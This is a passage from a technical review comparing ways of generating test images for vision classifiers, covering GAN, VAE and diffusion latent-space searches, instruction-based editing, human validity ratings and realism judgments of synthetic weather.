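and succeeds when $L(p)$ is negative. Suppose that $c$ is 0.2 and that the classifier starts with 0.90 for "palace" and 0.05 for "castle", so $L = 1.05$. If the search reaches 0.35 for "palace" and 0.60 for "castle", $L = -0.05$ and the test is complete. The margin prevents the search from stopping at a near-tie.

The search starts with every addition at zero, then follows the gradient of $L$ to adjust them all together. Dunn and colleagues considered penalizing large additions but found this unnecessary, because the total grew slowly enough to remain acceptably small when the classifier failed. A small change inside the generator can still alter many pixels. In all 1,000 tests, the finished image was much further from its seed than the usual pixel limits allow.

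The generator, BigGAN, has 18 layers, and only the first six were changed. Early layers work on a coarse grid, where one number affects a large patch of the final picture, and the later layers fill in detail to match. If an early change moves a dog to the left, the later layers draw fur in the new place and grass in the old one. A change near the end covers only a small area and has few layers after it to adjust the rest of the picture, so it mostly affects edges and surface texture.

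It is less clear which layers control colour. Dunn and colleagues cite earlier work that puts it in the later layers, with edges and materials. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020), Dunn, Hanu and colleagues had put it in the early layers, with shape. Both may be right, since an object's overall colour is a coarse property and a coloured edge is a fine one.

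The choice of generator layer affects which models look robust. In the 2020 experiments, classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes did better than ordinary classifiers when fine features were changed, but worse when coarse ones were. A test that changed only the last few layers, which control fine features, would therefore have favoured those classifiers, while changing only the first few would have put them at a disadvantage.

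### Editing by written instruction

Neither method lets the tester choose what to change. The search moves towards whatever makes the classifier fail, and someone must look at the images afterwards to work out what changed. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, start from a named feature instead. Their tool, SeFaR, edits images with a diffusion model that follows written instructions.

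A test begins with a requirement that has a precondition and a postcondition. One example, based on the Virginia driving code, is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the car will not accelerate. The tester also writes a feature tree of things that should make no difference. For this requirement, "vehicle in front" branches into type (truck, bus and sedan) and colour (black, green and blue). Each level also has an open slot for unlisted features.

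SeFaR doesn't check whether a feature is irrelevant to the requirement, so a person who knows the domain has to leave out any that aren't. For example, if the requirement were about stopped school buses, changing the vehicle's type would remove the precondition.

Each round has the same sequence:

1. The tester supplies 100 images on which the model meets the requirement.
2. The editing model makes ten altered versions of each image for the chosen feature. ChatGPT writes the instruction from a template, together with a list of changes to avoid.
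3. SeFaR runs the tested model on the 1,000 results and keeps those that break the postcondition.
4. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, compares each failing image with its original and describes what changed.
5. SeFaR groups similar descriptions, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and the most common groups become the features for the next round.

In the driving example, the first round replaced the whole vehicle, and the failures pointed to its colour and type. The next round changed only the colour, and SeFaR singled out green, blue and teal, which was not in the original tree.

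A change that is common among failures does not necessarily cause them. If the editing model often paints cars blue, many failing images will show blue cars even if the tested model ignores colour. The later rounds partly address this by editing the suspected feature on its own and measuring how often the tested model fails.

Mozumder and colleagues tested SeFaR on three sets of images. In the table below, "Precondition kept" is the share of edited images that still met the precondition.

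| Images | Tested model | Precondition kept | Examples of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | sets steering and acceleration | 91.3% | green vehicle 39.7%, blue vehicle 11.3%, truck 10.5% |
| Experimental NASA rover on a campus | detects traffic cones and pedestrians | 95.5% | changes to several features caused more failures than single ones |
| Mars surface | marks large rocks | 99.7% | dust storm 2.4%, strong winds 0%, sun glare 0% |

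On average, 93.4% of the edited images kept the precondition and 16.3% of the tests failed. The 16.3% excludes several combinations in which the first round found no failures, such as background changes under four of the driving requirements, so the failure rate over everything that Mozumder and colleagues tried would be lower.

Mozumder and colleagues also relied on other networks to check the preconditions. The classifiers for the driving images were 94.5% accurate on average, so they can't measure a rate of 91.3% very precisely. In the worst case, where all the images that lost the precondition were among the failures, roughly 40% of the failures would be false (6.6 out of 16.3). They looked at images from the combination with the lowest score and concluded that the edits had kept the precondition and the classifier was wrong.

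Some of the highest failure rates came from the least specific edits. One requirement was that a car in the leftmost lane, outside an intersection, should not steer left. When SeFaR changed the whole background, the model broke this rule in 90.3% of tests. The failure rate was 29.1% when only the lighting changed, 26.7% when only a traffic-light pole changed, and 51.3% when both changed. But combining changes did not always raise the failure rate. Green trucks caused failures in 25.5% of tests, a lower rate than for green vehicles in general.

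Mozumder and colleagues report no hand-coded baseline, so their results do not show whether a program that simply recoloured the vehicle's pixels would have revealed the same problem with green. In the driving and rover tests, even the starting images were synthetic, produced by generators that the researchers had fine-tuned on each dataset. Only the Mars tests started from real photographs.

### Measuring robustness as a distance in latent space

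The tests so far produce a list of failures or a failure rate. Pixel-based research often reports a distance instead, the size of the smallest change that fools the classifier. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, calculate the same quantity in latent space. They encode a real image as a latent vector $l$ with $n$ coordinates and search for the smallest change $\Delta l$ that makes the classifier misread the decoded picture. They measure its size as

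$$\frac{\|\Delta l\|_2}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

A typical latent vector has a length of about 1 on this scale, so a distance of 0.1 is about a tenth of that length. The average distance over many images is a robustness score, and higher is better.

The distance has a probabilistic meaning because Buzhinsky and colleagues tie it to a model of natural variation. They add random noise to a latent vector and then shrink the result:

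$$l' = \frac{l + \epsilon u}{\sqrt{1 + \epsilon^2}}$$

Here $u$ is a vector of standard Gaussian noise and $\epsilon$ sets its strength. If the coordinates of $l$ have variance 1, the sum has variance $1 + \epsilon^2$, and the division brings it back to 1. The noisy vectors therefore follow the same distribution as the originals, whereas adding noise to pixels changes the distribution of the images. Under this model, small changes are more probable than large ones, so a classifier that fails at a small distance fails on a fairly likely variation.

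The search starts from the shrunken vector, $l/\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}$, and follows gradients until the classifier makes a mistake. It can then restart from another point, with the distance to that mistake as the new limit. Gradient search may miss a closer mistake, so the score tends to overstate robustness.

Buzhinsky and colleagues compared classifiers trained in the ordinary way with classifiers trained on images covered in visible noise. These are their results for two tasks, with $\epsilon = 0.5$ for the latent distance:

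| Task | Training | Accuracy on clean images | Pixel distance | Latent distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female face | ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.0972 |
| Male or female face | with noise | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.0957 |
| Bedroom or church | ordinary | 98.0% | 0.0031 | 0.1062 |
| Bedroom or church | with noise | 93.5% | 0.0167 | 0.0976 |

Noise training made the pixel distance 3.5 times as large for faces and 5.4 times as large for scenes, but the latent distance fell slightly for both. Across the five classifiers in each task, latent robustness followed accuracy on clean images rather than pixel robustness. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2023) report the same pattern in the journal version, which covers four image tasks.

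This is good evidence that the two distances measure different properties, but weaker evidence that latent distance adds much information beyond ordinary accuracy, since latent distance and accuracy rose and fell together. The classifiers were also small, with about 300,000 parameters each. For handwritten digits, pixel and latent robustness did agree, but the search had to go so far that it reached parts of the latent space where the generator had not been trained.

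Scores from different generators are not comparable, because the same distance in latent space can produce a slight change of expression with one generator and a different face with another. A ranking of classifiers is therefore meaningful only if all of them are tested with the same generator.

### Using other models to hold the label fixed

An image's label is less likely to change over a short distance in latent space, but it still can. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, check the label at every step using three foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data. One of them, CLIP, matches pictures to phrases such as "an image of a dog".

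The procedure starts from a labelled photograph. A generator called VQGAN alters it slightly in the direction that increases the tested model's error, and the three judges vote on what the new image shows. If the majority still gives the original label, the next alteration builds on this image. If not, the procedure goes back to the last image that passed and stops. It makes at most 50 alterations and, unlike the genetic algorithm, doesn't stop at the tested model's first mistake.

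The score divides the model's accuracy on the altered images by its accuracy on the originals:

$$\text{FMR} = \frac{\text{accuracy on altered images}}{\text{accuracy on original images}} \times 100\%$$

ResNet-50 classifies 30.59% of the generated images and 76.26% of ordinary photographs correctly, and dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of 40.1%. Without the division, a model would look fragile just for having poor accuracy on ordinary photographs. The division can't fully correct for the fact that each model is tested on images made specifically against it.

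Testers use the vote to check an image's label instead of assuming it is correct, but the judges' weaknesses affect the result. If people can recognise an altered dog and the judges can't, the procedure discards that image, so the test contains only images the judges can recognise. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy varies between classes, so the altered images are harder for some classes than for others. They also expect general-purpose judges to do badly in specialised areas such as medical imaging, where a tester would need a specialised model instead.

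The choice of generator mattered less. When Zhang and colleagues replaced VQGAN with four other generators, including two diffusion models, ResNet-50's score stayed between 39.7% and 42.4%. They note that the alteration could instead be a rotation or added noise, which requires no learned generator. A tester could therefore apply the same label check to hand-coded images and compare them with generated ones under equal conditions.

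### What generation costs

Every search described here generates many images for each one that it returns, so the time per image matters a great deal. Maryam and colleagues measured these averages, in milliseconds, on one graphics card:

| Dataset | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.27 | 0.70 | 961 |
| House numbers | 4.07 | 1.75 | 1,213 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 2.51 | 1.73 | 1,903 |
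| ImageNet | 11.92 | 20.68 | 1,946 |

The diffusion model is slow because each of its many denoising steps runs a large network. Maryam and colleagues mainly judge efficiency by the number of search rounds, and by that measure the diffusion model did well. On MNIST, with the larger of their two starting step sizes, it needed an average of 27 rounds to cause a mistake, compared with 63 for the VAE.

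The VAE search needs more rounds than the diffusion search to find a failure, but it takes far less time. Each round generates 25 images, so the diffusion search made about 670 images for every failure and the VAE search about 1,570. At the speeds in the table, generating those images one at a time takes nearly 11 minutes with the diffusion model and less than half a second with the VAE. A tester could therefore run about 1,500 VAE searches in the time one diffusion search takes.

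Training the generators takes additional time. For MNIST, it took 6 minutes for the VAE, 9 for the GAN and 405 for the diffusion model, which Maryam and colleagues adapted from an existing version of Stable Diffusion because training one from scratch was not feasible. For ImageNet, they list 21,600 minutes (15 days) for training the GAN on the whole dataset and only 30 minutes for adapting a finished diffusion model to individual classes (teddy bears and pizzas), so the two times are not directly comparable.

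Gradient search reduces the number of images but doesn't always save time. Speth and colleagues needed about 5 milliseconds per test with their small VAE, after 50 minutes of training. Dunn and colleagues needed 0.8 minutes per test for large ImageNet pictures. They point out that bigger search steps would be faster but produce cruder tests.

### Missing images, inherited bias and unintended edits

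Tests can include only images that the generator can make, and GANs can fail to reproduce parts of their training data. Dunn and colleagues suspected this when their GAN readily removed leaves from around oranges but rarely added them around lemons. They argue that a generator needs to cover only enough of the data to expose some faults. That is a fair defence of a tool for finding faults, but when coverage is incomplete, a search that finds none is weak evidence that the model is sound.

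VAEs can instead produce blurred images. Speth and colleagues could not test a classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, because the VAE they trained on it blurred every reconstruction. They also acknowledge that their method can reveal only faults whose characteristics are present in the training data and encoded in the latent space. For example, if the data contains no snow-covered signs, the search will not produce any, so it cannot reveal that the classifier handles them badly.

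The problem is worse when the generator and the classifier learn from the same images. Maryam and colleagues trained or fine-tuned each generator on the classifier's own training data to keep the comparison fair, but this gives both networks the same gaps. Failures are then hard to interpret, as the traffic-sign results show. The "bicycles crossing" sign had only 270 training images, and 1,997 of its 2,000 tests failed. "No entry" had 1,110 training images, and 2.6% of its tests failed. The classifier may be bad at recognising rare signs, or the VAE may be bad at drawing them, and the failure rates alone don't show which. Speth and colleagues think the sign's design also matters, because "no entry" and "stop" have distinctive shapes and colours that make them easier to recognise.

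An editing model trained on a much wider collection of images can produce conditions that are missing from the classifier's data. SeFaR produced dust storms for the Mars tests, although the available photographs contained none. Without a real example for comparison, nobody could check whether the generated storms matched what the rover's camera would record.

Generators also make unrequested changes. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their altered images tended to shift the colours of the originals, even though the aim was only to increase the model's error. An instruction to change a background can also change the light on the road. This weakens the main advantage of a named edit, because if a model fails after the instruction "make the car green", the green may not be the cause. SeFaR's before-and-after comparison helps to detect such side effects, but only those that the vision-language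 model describes.

Visible artefacts cause a similar difficulty. About half of the smallest face changes that Buzhinsky and colleagues found at $\epsilon = 0.5$ produced them, although the altered vectors were more probable than the originals under the generator's distribution. The search finds changes that cause misclassification, whether the error comes from a flaw in the classifier or in the generator. Images at $\epsilon = 1$ looked better because the stronger shrinking starts the search closer to an average face.

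These errors arose during the search, not from encoding and decoding alone. The classifier with ordinary training was 97.5% accurate on faces before reconstruction and 98.4% accurate after it. Any tester can run the same control by classifying the reconstructed seed before changing it.

Dunn and colleagues argue that a test can be valid even if the image has artefacts. If a classifier labels an unrealistic palace correctly but labels it a castle when clouds are added, it is relying on the wrong feature. The argument holds when only the clouds have changed. If the same edit also smeared the towers, the tester cannot tell which change caused the error.

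## Human checks of whether generated images are valid and correctly labelled

A search ends when the tested model returns an unexpected label, but someone has to confirm that the image shows what the test expects. Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people to check images from pixel-level tools and learned generators. Maryam and colleagues recruited 364 people to check images from three learned generators. In both studies, people often saw a class other than the expected one, or nothing they could recognise. How often this happened depended heavily on the dataset, the generator and the search.

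### Pixel-level tools and learned generators

Riccio and Tonella compared five tools. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of a real image. SINVAD searches the latent space of a learned generator by adding a random number to one coordinate at a time. Feature Perturbations, by Dunn and colleagues, alters the early layers inside a GAN. DeepJanus converts a digit into a drawing with adjustable control points, moves the points and converts the drawing back into pixels. A person designed the drawing format, so DeepJanus uses no learned generator.

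Each tool had to produce 100 misclassified images of a 5 for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, a collection of small house-number photographs. For ImageNet, the target was 20 misclassified images of pizza. Riccio and Tonella left DeepJanus out of the ImageNet test because they found no suitable drawing format for photographs. They set no limit on how long a tool could search.

Two people rated each image. For digits, they chose one of the ten digits or an option such as "not a handwritten digit". For ImageNet, they chose one of four options: pizza, the class the model had predicted, another real-world object, or no real-world object. Each survey included one question with an obvious answer, and Riccio and Tonella accepted responses only from people who got it right. They also dropped any image whose two raters disagreed about whether it was valid.

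The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages and totals. Every image counted here was misclassified, so those in the "label kept" column are true failures.

| Dataset | Tool | Images | Raters agreed | Valid | Label kept | Label kept, as share of valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 100 | 93 | 75 | 69 | 92% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 100 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 99% |
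| MNIST | SINVAD | 100 | 96 | 96 | 56 | 58% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 100 | 94 | 93 | 50 | 54% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 100 | 96 | 96 | 89 | 93% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 100 | 68 | 52 | 41 | 79% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100 | 73 | 70 | 35 | 50% |
| SVHN | SINVAD | 100 | 74 | 67 | 6 | 9% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 100 | 75 | 61 | 28 | 46% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 100 | 76 | 46 | 4 | 9% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 20 | 20 | 18 | 17 | 94% |
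| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 20 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100% |

On MNIST, the learned generators produced convincing digits, but nearly half of them were no longer 5s. The difference was larger on house numbers, where SINVAD's images were more often valid than DeepXplore's (90% against 77% of those on which the raters agreed) but included only 6 true failures to DeepXplore's 41. A tester would need to inspect about 17 of SINVAD's images to find one true failure, but only two or three of DeepXplore's.

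Tools without learned generators also fail to preserve labels on this dataset. DeepJanus did as badly as SINVAD, and half of DLFuzz's valid images no longer looked like 5s, although DLFuzz adds only faint noise. The photographs are small and blurred, and sometimes include neighbouring digits. Riccio and Tonella report no ratings of unaltered house numbers, so some of the mismatches between image and label may have existed before the tools altered the images.

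SINVAD's poor results on SVHN and ImageNet have been attributed to its unrestricted search. Feature Perturbations keeps the values inside the generator within the range seen during training, and SINVAD does not. That may explain the gap on SVHN, but on MNIST Feature Perturbations preserved labels slightly less often than SINVAD.

DeepXplore generated invalid images because its light setting turned some seed images almost completely white or black. The tool can limit the size of each step but not the total change, so small steps add up. Riccio and Tonella recommend capping the distance from the seed, and any hand-coded brightness test could do the same.

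On ImageNet, all 20 images from Feature Perturbations were true failures, the best result of any tool. But 20 images of one class are weak evidence, because a tool that spoiled 10% of its images would still produce 20 good ones out of 20 about 12% of the time. SINVAD's 83% is based on only six images, because the raters disagreed about ten of its 20 and agreed that four were invalid.

The study compares complete tools, each with its own search and its developers' recommended settings, so it can't show how much of a difference between them comes from the generator. DLFuzz and DeepXplore are also mainly adversarial tools, so they don't represent hand-coded fog or blur well.

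### Automated validators

Human ratings are slow and cost money, so Riccio and Tonella also tried two programs, DAIV and SelfOracle, that check validity automatically. Both train a VAE on the classifier's training images, use it to reconstruct each test image, and reject the image if the reconstruction is poor, on the theory that a VAE can't accurately reconstruct something unlike its training data.

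To set its threshold, DAIV needs a second collection of images that are definitely outside the task, such as clothing for a digit classifier. It picks the threshold that best separates those images from the training images. SelfOracle fits a statistical curve to the reconstruction errors on training images and puts the threshold where it would wrongly reject a chosen share of them, which Riccio and Tonella set at 0.01%.

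On average, the validators agreed with people on 78% of images. The raters agreed on 914 images and considered 819 of them valid, so a program that accepted everything would have been right about 90% of the time. The validators' 78% therefore does not seem to be a good match, although Riccio and Tonella call it one.

Of the 95 images that people considered invalid, DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29, all of them house numbers. On MNIST, both programs accepted all 19 invalid images, while DAIV rejected 138 valid ones and SelfOracle 60. Most of these wrongly rejected digits came from DeepXplore and DLFuzz. MNIST digits have a perfectly black background, so a little grey noise makes an image unusual for the VAE without making the digit harder for a person to read.

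On ImageNet, by contrast, both programs accepted every image, including four SINVAD images that people had rejected as showing no real object. Riccio and Tonella describe such images as incoherent patches of unrelated elements. ImageNet is so varied that the VAE had learned to rebuild almost every kind of edge, texture and colour, so it could rebuild these patches whether or not the parts formed an object. DAIV's outside images, which were photographs of celebrities' faces, didn't help because the VAE could rebuild many of the faces too.

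These validators are also biased towards learned generators, which train on the same kind of data and are meant to produce images that resemble it. They accepted at least 97% of SINVAD's images as valid on every dataset, including the house numbers that yielded six true failures. Neither validator checks the label, a weakness that Maryam and colleagues cite as a reason for relying on people instead.

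### Three learned generators with the same search

Maryam and colleagues gave their VAE, GAN and diffusion model the same genetic search, the same limit on rounds and 100 seeds each, which avoided one of the main problems in comparing complete tools. The starting step was either one ten-thousandth (low) or one thousandth (high) of the range of each generator's latent values. Two people rated each misclassified image. The study tested no hand-coded or pixel-level method, so it can't show whether any of the three generators is better than a brightness change.

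Many of the misclassified images generated for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, failed the human checks. With the high step, the classifier recognised 87 of the diffusion model's 100 seeds, and the search turned all 87 into misclassifications. Raters considered 54 of those valid, and 37 of the valid images were true failures because they still showed the expected class. The GAN began with 69 usable seeds, and the search turned all of them into misclassifications. Raters considered 22 of those valid, and only 5 were true failures.

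The diffusion model produced about seven times as many true failures as the GAN (37 against 5). Maryam and colleagues give the multiple as 32 in their text, which doesn't match their table and appears to be the difference between the two counts. The counts below come from the table and use the high step. Each entry lists misclassified images, valid ones and true failures, in that order.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
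|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| ImageNet pizzas | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

On MNIST the order reverses, with 42 true failures from the GAN, 36 from the VAE and 12 from the diffusion model. Maryam and colleagues suggest that small, simple images contain too little information for the diffusion process to work well. Their diffusion model had also been trained on colour images before they adapted it to greyscale digits.

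On house numbers, the diffusion model caused the most misclassifications (95) but the fewest true failures (4), so raw failure counts would have misled a tester. Percentages can also mislead. The VAE's valid teddy bears kept their label more often than the diffusion model's (64% against 56%), but the VAE produced only nine true failures because the classifier recognised just 14 of the VAE's 100 seeds.

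The step size also affected how the generators ranked. With the low step, the diffusion model produced 15 true failures on house numbers, more than the VAE's 7 or the GAN's 5. On MNIST, it was narrowly ahead with 6, against 5 for the GAN and 2 for the VAE. Maryam and colleagues find no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or labels across all the generators. That is fair overall, but the diffusion model's drop from 15 to 4 on house numbers with the larger step shows that testers should still check the step size for their own generator and task. A step that is the same fraction of each generator's range may change some generators' images more visibly than others'.

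Limiting how far the search can go may recover some of the lost images. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* describes a method that keeps latent vectors closer to the centre of the space. At its best setting on MNIST, it raised the share of failing images that passed the assessors' check from 44% to 80%. Without the limit, the search used 42 seeds for every image that passed. On CIFAR-10, the pass rate fell slightly when the limit was tightened beyond the best setting.

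### Different results from the same generator

Riccio and Tonella and Maryam and colleagues both used BigGAN to make ImageNet pizzas, with very different results:

| Study | Method | Misclassified images | Valid | True failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riccio and Tonella | Feature Perturbations | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Riccio and Tonella | SINVAD | 20 | 6 | 5 |
| Maryam and colleagues | genetic search, low step | 87 | 77 | 36 |
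| Maryam and colleagues | genetic search, high step | 99 | 86 | 44 |

The difference between 20 out of 20 and 44 out of 99 is too large to be chance. The most obvious explanation is that the methods use the generator differently. Feature Perturbations adjusts BigGAN's early layers, while the other two methods change the starting vector. Of those two, only the genetic search limits the vector's coordinates.

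The studies differed in other ways. One tested VGG16 and the other VGG19. Riccio and Tonella's raters could choose only pizza or the class that the model had predicted. Maryam and colleagues offered eight named alternatives, which gave raters more chances to decide that an odd-looking pizza was something else. Nobody can say how much each difference contributed without an experiment that changes one at a time. The comparison shows that a result for BigGAN with one search does not carry over to BigGAN with another.

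Pizza images may also keep their labels more easily than images of most other classes. In Maryam and colleagues' study, all three generators preserved the label more often for pizzas than for teddy bears, at both step sizes. Pizza was the only ImageNet class Riccio and Tonella tested, so their ImageNet figures could be too high for ImageNet as a whole.

Another possible cause of lost labels is that the seed never showed the right object. Both the GAN and the diffusion model in Maryam and colleagues' study started from generated seeds, and the only check on a seed was that the classifier gave it the expected label. An earlier human study of BigGAN, which appears in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, suggests that this check is not enough. The procedure was:

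1. Generate an image of a requested class and skip it if the classifier disagrees with that class.
2. Pick another class at random and search for an edit that makes the classifier choose it, gradually allowing larger edits until one works.
3. Ask five people whether the unedited image shows the requested class, and discard the pair if most say no.
4. Ask those who said yes whether the edited image still shows it.

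For each classifier and type of edit, people saw an average of about 192 unedited images and rejected about 53, or 28%, although the classifier had accepted every one. Raters may have rejected some images because they didn't know the categories well enough, since ImageNet includes many dog breeds and bird species that few people can name.

Dunn and colleagues later took their figure of about 80% label preservation from this study, but it applies only to images whose unedited version had passed the human vote. Without that vote, the share of edited images showing the requested class could be closer to 58% (0.72 × 0.80). Dunn and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that the generator consistently produces the right class, which is hard to reconcile with voters rejecting 28% of the unedited images.

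Riccio and Tonella suggest making new seeds with a learned generator, running them through an automated validator and then applying faint pixel changes. This combination would give testers the generator's variety and something like DLFuzz's high rate of label preservation. However, the validators they tested ignore labels, so a person would still need to check each seed's label.

### Comparisons that rely more on automated measures

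In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Hajyahmed and colleagues (2025) compared four tools without human raters. DeepHunter applies hand-coded changes such as rotation and brightness adjustments. DeepFault alters pixels to activate neurons that it associates with errors. SINVAD searches the latent space of a VAE. AdvGAN is a learned network, but it produces a faint pattern to add to an existing image, so its results should be grouped with those for adversarial noise rather than those for generators that can change an object's shape or position.

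Mzoughi and colleagues measured both the share of seeds that led to at least one failure and the share of generated images that were misclassified. On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter found a failure for 72% of its seeds, but only 6% of its images were misclassified. The two measures can differ this much when a tool generates many images per seed.

Neither measure accounts for validity. SINVAD scored 100% on both for ImageNet because its VAE could not handle large photographs and produced invalid images, some of them plain black. Mzoughi and colleagues discounted the score for this reason, but SINVAD would have ranked first on failure rates alone.

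Mzoughi and colleagues judged how natural an image looked by its distance from the seed image on LPIPS, a neural-network measure of visual difference. The black images scored badly (0.94, where lower is better), so LPIPS can detect gross damage. But an image can look natural despite being far from its seed, and a small distance does not guarantee that the label is still correct. SINVAD's MNIST images scored 0.29, which Mzoughi and colleagues describe as relatively natural. Nobody checked the labels of those images, and in Riccio and Tonella's study 42% of SINVAD's valid MNIST images had changed to another digit.

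*DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) compares a learned generator with hand-coded changes more directly. The tool searches a GAN's latent space for images on which two classifiers disagree. The baseline, DRfuzz, looks for them by applying coded mutations to seed images. With equal running time on eight pairs of classifiers, DiffGAN found on average about four times as many disagreements as DRfuzz.

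Looking for images on which two models disagree avoids part of the labelling problem. If an image clearly belongs to one class, two different predictions can't both be right, so at least one model is wrong. Someone still has to label the image to find out which. DiffGAN generates images from random vectors with no requested class, so the study does not measure label preservation.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues did use human judgement for validity. Three experts looked at samples of 364 to 384 images per tool for each pair of classifiers, without knowing which tool had made them, and a majority decided whether each image was valid. From these rates, Aghababaeyan and colleagues estimated how many valid images a two-hour run produced:

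| Classifier pair | DiffGAN valid | DRfuzz valid | DiffGAN valid images | DRfuzz valid images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 91% | 82% | 8,292 | 1,999 |
| MNIST 2 | 80% | 79% | 6,555 | 1,945 |
| MNIST 3 | 90% | 81% | 10,286 | 4,882 |
| MNIST 4 | 81% | 75% | 6,535 | 1,430 |
| CIFAR-10 1 | 78% | 67% | 113,393 | 31,422 |
| CIFAR-10 2 | 71% | 58% | 79,613 | 7,782 |

DiffGAN had the higher validity rate for every pair, but this may be due to filtering rather than to the GAN itself. Both tools use a GAN's discriminator to remove images that look fake. DiffGAN then also removes any image whose structural similarity to the closest real training image is below 40%. Aghababaeyan and colleagues name these filters as the main reason for its higher validity. They could have run the same similarity filter on DRfuzz's images. The filter may also discard unusual but valid images, because it keeps only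 those that resemble the training images.

A later part of the same study shows how much validity depends on the raters. Aghababaeyan and colleagues paid a labelling company to assign a digit or the label "invalid" to 1,200 MNIST images per tool for each pair of classifiers. The company rejected at most 3% of DiffGAN's images in any set, whereas the experts rejected between 9% and 20%. For DRfuzz, the company rejected 2% to 10% and the experts 18% to 25%. The company's images came from one-hour runs, which may explain part of the gap. The experts also had stricter instructions to reject incomplete digits and even blends of two digits. A difference of ten percentage points between two studies may therefore be due more to the instructions than to the generators.

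Validity scores also depend on how a study treats uncertain images. Riccio and Tonella calculate validity after removing images on which the raters disagreed, while Maryam and colleagues keep those images in the total, which lowers the generator's score. For SINVAD's pizzas, Riccio and Tonella's method gives a validity of 60% (6 out of 10), but Maryam and colleagues' method would give 30% (6 out of 20). Weissl and colleagues let raters answer "unsure" about the label and report the share of such answers as a separate ambiguity score, so difficult images remain visible in the results.

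DiffGAN also scored higher on two automated measures of diversity. One is the entropy of the pixel values, which is high when many brightness levels occur about equally often, so images of random static would score very well. The other compares features that a neural network extracts from the images, which is closer to what a tester cares about, but it doesn't measure how many different faults the images expose.

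### Recognisable images and useful tests

Human ratings of validity and labels can establish that a failing image is usable, meaning that people agree on what it shows and the vision model got it wrong. By that standard, DLFuzz did best on MNIST, and the diffusion model did well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. No study here rated both, so we can't tell which is better on the same task.

Riccio and Tonella's raters did not have to judge whether an image looked real. They could recognise a 5 under faint noise and accept it as valid, even though a scanner might never produce that noise. DLFuzz's 99% pass rate on MNIST is therefore not evidence that the failures it finds resemble those a model would make in use.

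The number of true failures is also a poor guide to how much each one matters. All 98 of DLFuzz's true failures on MNIST are 5s, and many of them may come from a single weakness, such as sensitivity to a background that isn't perfectly black. If so, retraining the classifier on slightly noisy digits could remove most of them. The six house numbers from SINVAD might come from six separate problems or only one, and it's impossible to tell which from the ratings.

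## Ratings of how realistic the images look

People can recognise a digit or a dog in an unrealistic image, so realism needs a separate test. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) altered the same photographs of driving scenes with hand-coded libraries and learned generators, then had three vision-language models judge how realistic the results looked. The best generators did far better than the libraries, but the study didn't have people check the images or run a driving model on them.

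### Adding bad weather to 40 photographs

Ruck and colleagues took 40 clear-day photographs from ACDC, a collection of driving scenes that also includes real fog, rain, snow and night. They used six tools to make a version of each photograph in each of those four conditions. Two were hand-coded libraries, imgaug and albumentations, which combine simple operations such as random noise for precipitation and a brightness curve for night. The other four were editing models that follow written instructions: Alibaba's Qwen Image Edit Plus, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and Black Forest Labs' Flux Kontext. The researchers gave all four models the same prompts, which asked for an identical scene in different weather.

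The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each compared the altered image with its original and accepted it only if the condition looked real and the rest of the scene was unchanged. The acceptance rate therefore reflects both realism and something close to label preservation. The judges also looked at 40 real photographs of each condition, but saw these one at a time and judged only their realism.

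The table gives acceptance rates. The rain figures for Flux and the two libraries, and the snow figure for imgaug, are calculated from the published averages and rejection counts.

| Images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 97.5% | 93.3% | 92.5% | 95.8% | 94.8% |
| Gemini | 92.4% | 86.7% | 85.8% | 95.8% | 90.2% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 91.6% | 81.7% | 85.8% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
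| Flux | 73.9% | 66% | 92.5% | 17.6% | 62.6% |
| imgaug | 61.7% | 19% | 8% | 15.8% | 26.3% |
| albumentations | 64.2% | 17% | 3.3% | 12.5% | 24.2% |
| Real photographs | 99.2% | 93.3% | 91.7% | 100% | 96.0% |

The best editor's rate was 3.6 times the best library's, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. The libraries did best on fog, probably because light fog mostly lowers contrast. Learned generators do not always produce realistic images: Flux did about as badly as the libraries on night scenes because it made many of them almost black.

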